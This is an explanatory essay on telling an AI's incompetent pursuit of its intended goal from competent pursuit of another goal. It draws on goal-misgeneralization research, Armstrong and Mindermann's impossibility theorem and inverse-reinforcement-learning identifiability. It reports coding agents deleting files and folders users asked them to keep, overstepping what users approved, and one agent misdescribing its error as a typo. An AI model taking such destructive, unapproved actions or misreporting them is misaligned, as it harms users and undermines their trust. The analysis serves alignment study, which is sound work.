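# Telling an incompetent attempt at the intended goal from a competent pursuit of another goal

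## Three explanations of the same failure

An AI system that does something its designers did not want may lack the ability to achieve the goal they intended, or it may be competently pursuing a different one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, treat these as different problems with different remedies. The two can look identical from the outside, because the same odd choice can be explained as a mistake in pursuing a normal goal or as a sensible step towards an unusual one.

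Take a coding agent, which is a language model that runs commands and edits files on a computer. A developer asks it to clean up a project and to leave one folder of old test data alone. The agent reports that it has finished, and the folder is gone. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, records this kind of failure, the deletion of something the developer had asked the agent to preserve, and classes it as a loss of context. That is already a diagnosis, and it has rivals:

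- Slips. The agent was pursuing the intended goal, a clean project with the folder intact, and made a random error, such as writing one path where another belonged. Slips come at a rate that does not depend on how much reasoning the job needs.
- A different goal. The agent was pursuing something else and did it well. Perhaps training left it with a goal closer to "as little clutter as possible", and the folder was the largest piece of clutter.
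- Bounded reasoning. The agent was pursuing the intended goal with too little computation, time, memory or foresight. The instruction came early in a long session and no longer influenced the agent's choices by the end, or the agent did not think far enough ahead to see that a command would reach the folder. Errors of this sort grow with the demands of the case.

Suppose the developer runs a hundred such jobs and loses the folder in ten. A 10% slip rate would explain that count. A goal that rewards freed disk space would also explain it if the folder was large in ten of the projects, as would a memory that fails in long sessions if ten of the sessions were long. The count alone can't distinguish these explanations, but knowing which ten jobs failed might help a good deal. Large folders and long sessions probably go together in real projects, though, and if they do, someone has to run a long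 session with a small folder to tell the last two explanations apart.

### The vocabulary

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A reward function expresses a goal as numbers that rate how good each action or outcome is. For the developer's request, it might be 1 for a clean project with the folder still there and 0 for anything else. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the system's errors, biases and limits. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then π = p(R).

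The three explanations differ in where they place the fault. Slips add random noise to the planner p but leave the reward R as intended. Bounded reasoning also leaves R as intended, but p falls further short as the cases get harder. A different goal changes R, while p still works well. An observer sees only part of the policy π, not R or p.

Capability is what a system could reliably do if someone directed it to, as opposed to what it does. It is a property of the planner, and researchers have defined it formally in several ways.

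Here a "goal" is a description that predicts a system's behaviour, and using the word does not imply that the system has wishes or is conscious. The nearest technical term is "behavioral objective", from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). It means the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) would recover. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. That description fits every observation but is useless. A goal is worth attributing when it is much shorter than a list of the system's actions and predicts what the system will do in untried situations. Whether something inside the system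 represents the goal is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" for an objective that a trained system actually uses in an internal search.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Each explanation calls for a different repair. A second check works well against slips. If the agent wrongly proposes a deletion in 10% of jobs, and a second copy independently approves 10% of wrong deletions, then wrong deletions get through in 1% of jobs. The same check is almost useless against a different goal, because the second copy has that goal too and approves for the same reason. If the cause is bounded reasoning, the check's value depends on what the second copy sees. A copy that reads the same long session may well lose track of the same instruction, while a fresh copy that sees only the instruction and the proposed command can easily compare them.

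Of the possible repairs, making the system more capable most needs a diagnosis first. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish two ways a policy that behaved well in training can fail in a new setting. It can act incompetently, which they call capability misgeneralization, or competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. They consider a policy that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, which scores the states a plan would lead to. Improving the transition model would probably reduce incompetent failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

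Suppose the coding agent can either clear the caches, which frees 2 gigabytes, or clear the caches and delete the developer's folder of test data, which frees 12. If its reward model gives the folder proper weight, a better transition model protects the folder, because the agent can now foresee which commands would affect it. If its reward model counts only freed space, the agent may have spared the folder so far only because it wrongly predicted that the deletion would fail, and so expected 2 gigabytes from either plan. With a better transition model, it expects 12 from the second plan and deletes the folder.

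So the explanations also imply different things about stronger systems. Errors from bounded reasoning should become less common as systems can reason more, at least on tasks of the same difficulty. Slips may become rarer with better training, but extra thinking time on a given task should do little to prevent them. Pursuit of a wrong goal should continue and become more effective.

Recent incidents show how hard it is to tell from events which explanation applies. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's account, since deleted from Reddit, of how the agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment, mistook junctions (pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk)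 for ordinary folders, and followed them into the working files. If that is what happened, a better model of the file system would have prevented it. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described a case in which the agent confused two ways of writing a Windows path, concluded that the user's profile folder was a misplaced backup, and erased it. The agent told the user, "Sorry, typo," but the article describes a false conclusion rather than a slip, since the command did exactly what that conclusion called for.

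In other cases, a different goal looks like a more plausible explanation. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which four agents received the same request to tidy up, and three of them destroyed an old configuration file. The study classifies the risk as one of authorization rather than capability, because an agent can complete the stated task and still take steps the user never approved. An agent that aims only to tidy has a different goal from one that aims to tidy within what the user would allow. But nobody had told these agents where the limits were, and inferring unstated limits is a skill, so the failure could also be one of competence.

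Today's agents are very capable and still delete files, but this doesn't necessarily mean they have the wrong goals. People give stronger agents longer jobs and wider permissions, so the demands grow along with the ability. A successful repair doesn't always reveal the cause either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists avoiding data-destructive actions among the aims of the model's safety training. Such training could work by correcting the goal, by making slips rarer, or by teaching the model to check before it deletes.

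### Where researchers have drawn the line

The distinction entered the alignment literature as a point about robustness, meaning how well a trained system copes with situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door, but a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same score in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may go just as reliably to a red object. If it goes to the red object, its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not.

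Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, represented this with two axes in *2-D Robustness* (2019), robustness of capabilities and robustness of alignment. The usual measure of robustness is a single number, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations. An agent that wanders into walls can get the same score as one that heads straight for the wrong object. Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always good, because for some systems one would prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He also conceded that he had no obvious way to measure his two axes, while the single number is easy to define.

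Readers of the post raised that weakness. One asked whether every capability failure is also an objective failure. Another offered the example of an image classifier that gets a picture wrong, and the first replied that the classifier has equally failed at the objective "classify pandas accurately". One commenter gave a better example from robotics. Some robots plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward function their engineers wrote by hand, and they do badly in new settings because the search cannot find a good plan. The commenter admitted that one could still assume the robot plans perfectly and work out some other reward function that its behaviour maximizes, since Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour cannot be separated into a planner and a reward without further assumptions. But the commenter thought this objection went too far, because in practice people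 have further information and can run experiments with prompting or fine-tuning (additional training on chosen examples). That is surely right for the robot, since anyone can read the reward function its engineers wrote. The objection has more force for a language model, which has no such written function to read.

*What is the alignment problem?* (2022), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives the simplest version of the split. It calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task "as well as it could". Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Anyone who alleges misalignment must therefore show that the system could have done what it did not do, which Leike thought was very hard in general. He gives the example of a customer service representative who leaves a question unanswered. The caller cannot tell whether the representative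 doesn't know the answer or has been told not to give it.

Under this scheme, an occasional slip counts as misalignment. An agent that keeps the folder in 99 runs out of 100 can do the task, so its one failure would be classed as misaligned. That would be strange, which is a reason to include the word "reliably" in the definition of capability. A failure can also count as misaligned when the agent has no rival goal. For example, an agent that could have reread its instructions but didn't has fallen short of what it could do.

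*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), draws the line differently. It calls a failure misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. The paper defines "know" very broadly. A system "knows" when the harm has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to state the reason; it is enough that researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity. By this definition, a loan-approval system that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, and so is a trading system whose training selected for an honest belief that its fraud was legitimate. When the reason is extrinsic,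 meaning that it lies in the outside world, the failure is a mistake. An example is a system that jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral, when it had no way of knowing about the funeral.

The definitions part company over the forgetful coding agent:

| Source | What makes a failure one of alignment | Must the system know it acts against intent? | An agent that loses track of an instruction in a long session |
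|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues; Ngo and colleagues | Competent pursuit of an objective other than the intended one | No | Capability failure |
| Leike | The system could have done better | No | Capability failure, unless it could have kept track |
| Shah and colleagues | Harm for reasons inside the system or its training that the designers would not endorse | Yes, in a sense that includes what it cannot state | Unclear |

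The last entry is unclear because two parts of the DeepMind account conflict. Shah and colleagues say that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, which covers a forgotten instruction. Yet the tendency to forget is a property of the system that the designers would not endorse, and the developer had supplied the instruction, so the test of intrinsic reasons seems to make it misalignment. The same difficulty affects their own example of a mistake, in which an AI system took a sarcastic suggestion to put glue on pizza as serious advice because it lacked the skill to recognize sarcasm. The older contrast between competence and objective is more useful for sorting explanations by what they predict, while the DeepMind definition is meant to group harms by how one might prevent them. For mistakes, the paper recommends more capable systems, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings,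 automatic checks on actions before they take effect, and deployment in stages. On Ngo and colleagues' argument, making the system more capable can backfire if the supposed mistake was really a wrong goal.

A single failure can also have several causes. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that 39% of the episodes in which an agent did more than the developer asked also involved a misreading of what the developer wanted. An agent may both care too much about keeping the project directory small and lose track of the instruction. If only one of these problems is fixed, the developer may still lose the folder, because the preference can persist after a reminder and the agent can still lose track of the instruction in a long session. A failure that continues after a repair therefore does not rule out the repaired problem as one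 of its causes.

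## Why behaviour alone cannot tell them apart

Even unlimited observation of a coding agent would not, on its own, establish why it deleted a folder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system's goal cannot be worked out from its behaviour alone, even if we know exactly what it would do in every possible situation. The paper is about people, whose preferences a helpful machine might try to learn by observation, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

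### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In their set-up, a system moves among states and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

The observer in this set-up knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in states it has never visited, and knows how the environment responds to each action. The observer can already predict every action, so more observation would be pointless.

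By the first theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. This proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it shows that requiring a goal to be compatible with behaviour does not restrict the goal.

Suppose a coding agent only ever gets two jobs: a short session with a small folder of test data, and a long session with a large folder. It keeps the small folder and deletes the large one. Two plausible explanations fit this behaviour. The agent may have the intended goal but lose track of instructions in long sessions, or it may competently pursue free disk space and leave small folders alone because deleting them would free little space.

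Armstrong and Mindermann describe three further pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. They use a reward function, here called D, that gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. For the two jobs, the rewards are:

| Job | Action | Zero reward | D | −D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Keep (what the agent does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short | Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
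| Long | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | Delete (what the agent does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. This planner ignores its input and puts out "keep on the short job, delete on the long one". Given zero reward, it puts out the same thing, which is the observed policy. On this account the agent has no goal and runs on reflex.
- The greedy planner with D. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On the short job keeping scores 1 against 0, and on the long job deleting scores 1 against 0, so it produces the observed policy. On this account the agent is perfectly rational and everything it does is exactly its goal.
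- The anti-greedy planner with −D. This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Keeping scores −1 against 0 on the short job, and deleting scores −1 against 0 on the long job, so the policy comes out the same again. On this account the agent gets every single choice wrong.

The last pair is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so whenever the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, its mirror image (−p, −R) fits equally well. The mirror image of the forgetful agent has the goal of destroying the folder, and it bungles short jobs and gets long ones right.

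The formal set-up uses deterministic policies, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it can imitate random-looking ones, so the argument also covers slips.

Acting on the wrong explanation can do substantial harm. Suppose a second system must pursue the first one's goal, whatever that is. Its regret is the most total reward it could have achieved under that goal minus the total it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017 for a related problem. It shows that whatever policy the second system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

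Pairing a reward function with its negative shows why. Take the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst policies' scores. Under that function, a policy's regret is how far its score falls below the best one. The negative reverses the ranking, so the regret becomes how far the policy's original score is above the worst one. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. For example, if keeping a folder is worth 1 and deleting it −1, or the other way round, then M is 2. A system that commits to either action risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases.

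This is a worst case over every conceivable goal, including goals nobody would take seriously. It shows how bad a mistake could be but not how likely it is. To say how likely, an observer needs the probability of the behaviour given each goal, and that depends on the planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The left-hand side is undefined without P(p), the probability of each possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

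### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. That preference is the usual way to reject contrived explanations, and it works against many theorems of this type.

Simplicity here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Given a program for a compatible planner and reward function, a little extra code yields the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given a program for the policy, a little extra code is also enough to build the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner runs the policy and ignores the reward function it is given. The reward function D runs the policy and returns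 1 if the action matches. The greedy planner is a short loop that picks the action with the highest reward.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 10,000 bits, applying a planner to a reward function takes 50, and building a degenerate pair from the policy takes 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 9,950 bits and the degenerate pairs take at most 10,100, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of this behaviour could be.

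Turning (p, R) into its mirror image (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so their descriptions are nearly the same length. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish the goal of protecting the folder from the goal of destroying it.

How much these claims prove depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation needs an enormous program. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore call a language c-reasonable if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its mirror image, adds at most c bits. The results can be proved for a c-reasonable language. Whether c is small enough to be reasonable is a matter of intuition, which is why they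 call the claims semi-formal.

Even a small c can matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight with each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits therefore changes the odds by a factor of about a million. Which explanation is favoured depends on the language, and there is no agreed way to choose the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, at least for people. A description of a human planner would have to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to sway judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and a person sometimes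 changes their mind after hearing an argument. So the sensible explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one, which they present as a sign of difficulty and not as proof.

The conjecture seems less secure for machines. If engineers write a robot's reward function by hand and attach a search algorithm to it, that pair may be the shortest way to produce the robot's behaviour. The true explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not favour a wrong explanation, though it still could not identify the right one. It's unclear whether this applies to language models, because nobody wrote their policies as a planner plus a reward.

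Could a better measure of simplicity help? Armstrong and Mindermann consider several:

- Counting running time as well as length. The greedy planner with D looks slow, because it has to run the whole policy once for each possible action. But if the planner can read the code of the reward function, a slightly longer planner can recognize D and run the policy just once. The indifferent planner was never slow.
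- Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone. Zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard pairs, but one can use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner with D in the others, and so divide the complexity in any proportion.

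Requiring a goal to be shorter than a list of actions and to predict new ones rules out D, which contains the entire policy and is as empty as the bottle cap's objective. It also rules out zero reward, which predicts nothing. It doesn't rule out the mirror images, because −R is as short as R and, with −p, predicts the same actions. To reject those, an observer has to assume that systems do not reliably work against their own goals. This assumption about planners is very sensible, but an observer can't derive it from behaviour.

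### Which ambiguities more evidence can remove

Researchers knew before 2017 that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous, but the older ambiguity is milder. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always acts optimally and ask what an observer can learn from watching it in several environments. Some ambiguity comes from how rewards are written down. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it mostly superficial. They include constant reward in the same category. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere, so no experiment can rule out constant reward.

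Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability: the same behaviour would be optimal under two goals that really differ. Observing behaviour in new environments can remove it. If the observer can freely choose how actions lead from state to state, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments, which grows only logarithmically, is enough. If the observer must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step does nearly as well as any other method.

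Suppose someone adds a third job to the two in the earlier example, with a long session and a small folder. If we know the agent acts optimally, a deletion in that job rules out the goal of removing only large folders. But if the planner is unknown, the deletion only adds a line to the policy. D and the indifferent planner each gain a matching line, and every reward function still has some planner that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the ambiguity between planner and reward as a separate kind, which may remain even after we observe the system in more tasks.

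The new job is still worth running, provided somebody has written down beforehand what the forgetful agent and the agent that removes large folders would each do. But it can't rule out all the explanations that nobody wrote down.

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related problem famous. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the past answers fit both. Asking for 68 + 57 would separate the two, but *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) gives a case in which further questions do not help. A man called Johnson always answers 115 when no instructor is there to correct him, the result one gets by adding the columns and forgetting to carry.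 Either he means addition and keeps making the same mistake, or he correctly computes a different function, one that carries only in an instructor's presence. The essay accepts the first description and says that a theory of meaning must leave room for it. Kripke's sceptic goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem about planners only limits what one can infer from a policy. The sceptic challenges the idea that there are any facts about what people mean, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains.

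An observer who assumes a particular planner can recover much more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much for the three planners researchers assume most often. An optimal planner always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational planner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and a higher β means fewer errors. A maximal causal entropy planner maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

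An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goal than one that doesn't. Optimal behaviour shows which policies are best but, except in tiny environments, not how the others rank. Behaviour from either of the two noisy planners reveals the full ranking, because the frequency of an error shows how much worse it is than the best choice. If a Boltzmann-rational agent keeps the folder nine times in ten, then keeping it is worth more than deleting it by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β. If it keeps the folder 99 times in 100, the gap is about 4.6/β. If an agent never deletes the folder, we learn that keeping it is better, but not by how much.

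Some ambiguity remains even then. Adding bonuses that cancel out over a path doesn't change behaviour in the original environment, and neither does moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping its average the same. But the second change can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose a command archives the folder half the time and erases it half the time. Rewards of 1 for archiving and −1 for erasing average to 0, and so do −1 for archiving and 1 for erasing, so the agent behaves the same under both. If the command always erases in the new environment, using it earns −1 under the first goal and 1 under the second.

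Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen whenever the two environments respond differently to actions, even if they differ in only one state. Some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are then as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. This is also a worst case, but it should concern anyone who infers a system's goal from its behaviour in training and then relies on that inference elsewhere.

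An observer who assumes the wrong planner may infer the wrong goal. If the observer assumes an optimal planner, any error in that assumption can make the inference fail. An observer who wrongly assumes a particular Boltzmann-rational planner is sure to recover the full ranking of policies only if the error is in the value of β. Under the same assumption, an observer who needs only the best policies can still find them if the true planner gives every action a nonzero probability and makes the best actions the most likely, but the inference can fail otherwise.

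That condition separates slips from bounded reasoning. An agent with a 10% slip rate meets it, since keeping the folder is still by far its most likely action. An agent that loses track of the folder in most long sessions does not, because deletion is its most likely action there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational errors will mistake this memory failure for a goal that favours deletion in long sessions. Better models of bounded planners can reduce this risk, though Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour.

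### What observers have besides the policy

The impossibility result applies to someone who knows only the policy, and people usually know more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

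If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code would settle the question as long as a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann add this condition, which is hard to meet for a trained network because nobody has labelled its variables.

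Prompting and fine-tuning, which the commenter on Mikulik's post suggested, are easier to use, but neither is enough on its own to overcome the limit set by the theorem.

A prompt is part of the situation a model faces, so the model's policy already includes its replies to every possible prompt. Suppose someone stops the coding agent late in a long session and asks which folder it should leave alone. The agent names the right folder, then deletes it. Most people would conclude that it hadn't forgotten the instruction, which assumes that whatever produced the answer was also available when the agent chose the command. That is plausible, but the agent may have recalled the instruction only because it was asked.

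Fine-tuning does provide evidence beyond the original policy's behaviour, because it produces a second policy to compare with the first. If a handful of examples is enough to make the agent protect folders in long sessions, observers will tend to conclude that it already had the ability, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. That conclusion depends on an assumption about how training works. Diagnosing the agent from its behaviour therefore still requires an assumption, but researchers can check assumptions about memory and training on other systems.

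People constantly judge what others want and where others have been foolish, without reading anyone's code, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. Agreement alone doesn't make the assumptions true, however. Even if they work well for judging people, who resemble one another, they may work badly for judging a language model.

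Something like this ability appears early in life and in other species. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested whether chimpanzees react differently to a person who won't give them food and a person who can't. As Tomasello (2022) describes the design in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, an experimenter repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel, and then on some trials failed to. In the three unwilling versions, he stared at the food, ate it himself, or teased the chimpanzee with it. The team matched each of these with two unable versions that looked much like it. To match the teasing, he either dropped the food by accident on the way or tried to push it through a hole that was too small.

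The chimpanzees got no food in any of the nine versions, but their reaction depended on why. They produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when the experimenter was unwilling to give them food than when he was unable to. Behne and co-authors used the same approach with human infants in 2005 and found the difference from nine months of age.

Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested 15 Tonkean macaques in a version of the experiment that used raisins and a feeding hole that an assistant could close with a shutter. The monkeys spent about 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when the experimenter was unwilling, holding it back at an open hole, and about 14% when she was unable to pass it because the shutter blocked her. They also looked away less when she was unwilling (32% of the time, against 47%). But a monkey that noticed only whether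 the hole was open would also grab more in the unwilling condition. Canteloup and Meunier conclude that the animals may have relied on movements, cues and physical obstacles. The chimpanzee study is harder to explain this way because its unwilling actions varied widely, and each closely resembled the unable action it was paired with.

These experiments don't contradict the theorem, because the apes had separate evidence of the experimenter's ability. They had watched him hand over food many times, and in the unable trials they could also often see what had gone wrong.

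Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015) found in *Not So Innocent* that toddlers can tell agents apart by the time and effort each spends on a goal, and that they prefer the one for whom the task is easier. When two agents refused to help, the children still preferred the more competent one but judged the less competent one to be nicer. Both agents had refused, so the refusal alone could not have produced this difference. Helping would have taken the competent agent very little effort, which makes its refusal look more like a lack of goodwill, while the other agent may have refused because helping was hard.

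## Stating each explanation so that it predicts different errors

An observer can compare a few specified planners even without being able to rule out every conceivable one. Each explanation then has to assign a probability to every action in every case, so that the system's behavior can favor one explanation over another. "It got confused" can't be tested this way because it fits any failure.

A simple model of slips takes the best action under the intended goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, in easy and hard cases alike. (Noisy-choice models, such as the Boltzmann-rational planner, also ignore how hard the best action was to find.)

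In a model of a different goal, the agent takes the best action under another reward function, R′. It makes an error every time that action differs from the best action under R, and only then.

A model of bounded reasoning gives the system a budget b, such as the number of steps it can look ahead, the number of seconds it has or the number of items it can remember. Each case requires some amount d. If b is at least d, the system acts well. Otherwise it acts on its unfinished reasoning. Errors become more common as cases require looking further ahead, allow less time or involve more to remember.

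These rates apply to single decisions. An agent that slips on 1% of its steps spoils about 10% of ten-step jobs and 63% of hundred-step jobs, so slips alone make long jobs fail more often. Bounded reasoning predicts more specifically that the error rate per step rises in longer jobs, or that one of two equally long jobs fails more often because it needs more foresight.

### Two rewards at different distances

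Suppose the intended goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and an agent can take either a reward of 2 that is one step away or a reward of 10 that is four steps away in another direction. An agent that looks only two steps ahead takes the 2 because it doesn't see the 10. A full planner that doesn't value the item worth 10 also takes the 2. If the 10 is instead two steps away, the short-sighted agent takes it, while the full planner still takes the 2.

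That settles the matter between these two, but a third agent complicates it. Suppose an agent plans perfectly and is impatient, so that a reward loses half its value with every step of delay. The 10 is worth 10/16, or about 0.6, at four steps, and the 2 is worth 1 at one step, so the agent takes the 2. At two steps the 10 is worth 2.5, and the agent takes it. Its choices match those of the short-sighted agent in both layouts, although nothing limits its reasoning. Two further layouts separate them:

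| Agent | 10 at four steps | 10 at two steps | 100 at four steps | 10 at four steps, with a sign pointing to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Plans fully, does not value the distant item | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plans fully, is impatient | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Plans fully, slips 10% of the time | 10, in 90% of runs | 10, in 90% of runs | 100, in 90% of runs | 10, in 90% of runs |

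The sign helps because it changes only how hard the reward is to find, while moving the reward also changes how long the agent has to wait for it. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses the same idea in an example with two stars in a maze. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue star when the orange one takes more searching, even though the path to the orange star hasn't become longer. An optimal planner wouldn't make both choices under any fixed pair of values for the two stars.

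A goal that values the orange star only when it is easy to find would also fit the behavior. But we would have to add a clause to that goal for every new layout, whereas a fixed limit on search predicts behavior in new layouts in advance.

### False beliefs and temptation

Systems can also fail because they lack information or change their minds. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers preferences along with both sources of failure.

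Their agent divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, a rule called hyperbolic discounting. If k is 1 and the steps are days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, it prefers the $100. The agent is called "sophisticated" if it foresees this change and "naive" if it doesn't.

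In the experiments, an agent walks across a grid to find lunch. A naive agent that likes the vegetarian cafe best takes the shortest path towards it, but goes into a donut store on the way. This is an odd route for an agent that simply wanted donuts, because another branch was closer to the start. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route to the cafe and avoids the temptation.

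Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its preferences, its beliefs about which places are open, its discount rate, its level of random noise and its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). Bayes' rule then assigns each combination a probability based on the agent's path. In one test, the agent ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

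Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that people don't just count choices. This is also a comparison with human opinion rather than a known preference, and Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority.

In another experiment, people explained a single walk without knowing what the agent knew. They appealed to false beliefs (such as not knowing that a closer donut store was open) or plain preferences more often than to temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower. One walk can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different behavior afterward. If someone tells the agent that the closer store is open, it should change its route if it hadn't known, but not if it prefers the farther store.

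### Agents that stop searching

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limit the agent's search for a plan. The agent draws a random budget of states it may examine and searches until the budget runs out. It then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens. In the main experiments, the budget averages about 38 states. The observer runs this planner forwards for each possible goal to infer which goal would have produced the moves seen so far.

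This makes it possible to learn a goal from a failed attempt. In a maze of doors, gems and single-use keys, an agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem. It hasn't realized that it needs two other keys to reach the gem, and it can now never reach it. Earlier plan recognition methods assumed that the goal was always achievable, so they could not explain such a run well. The model rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent uses its key.

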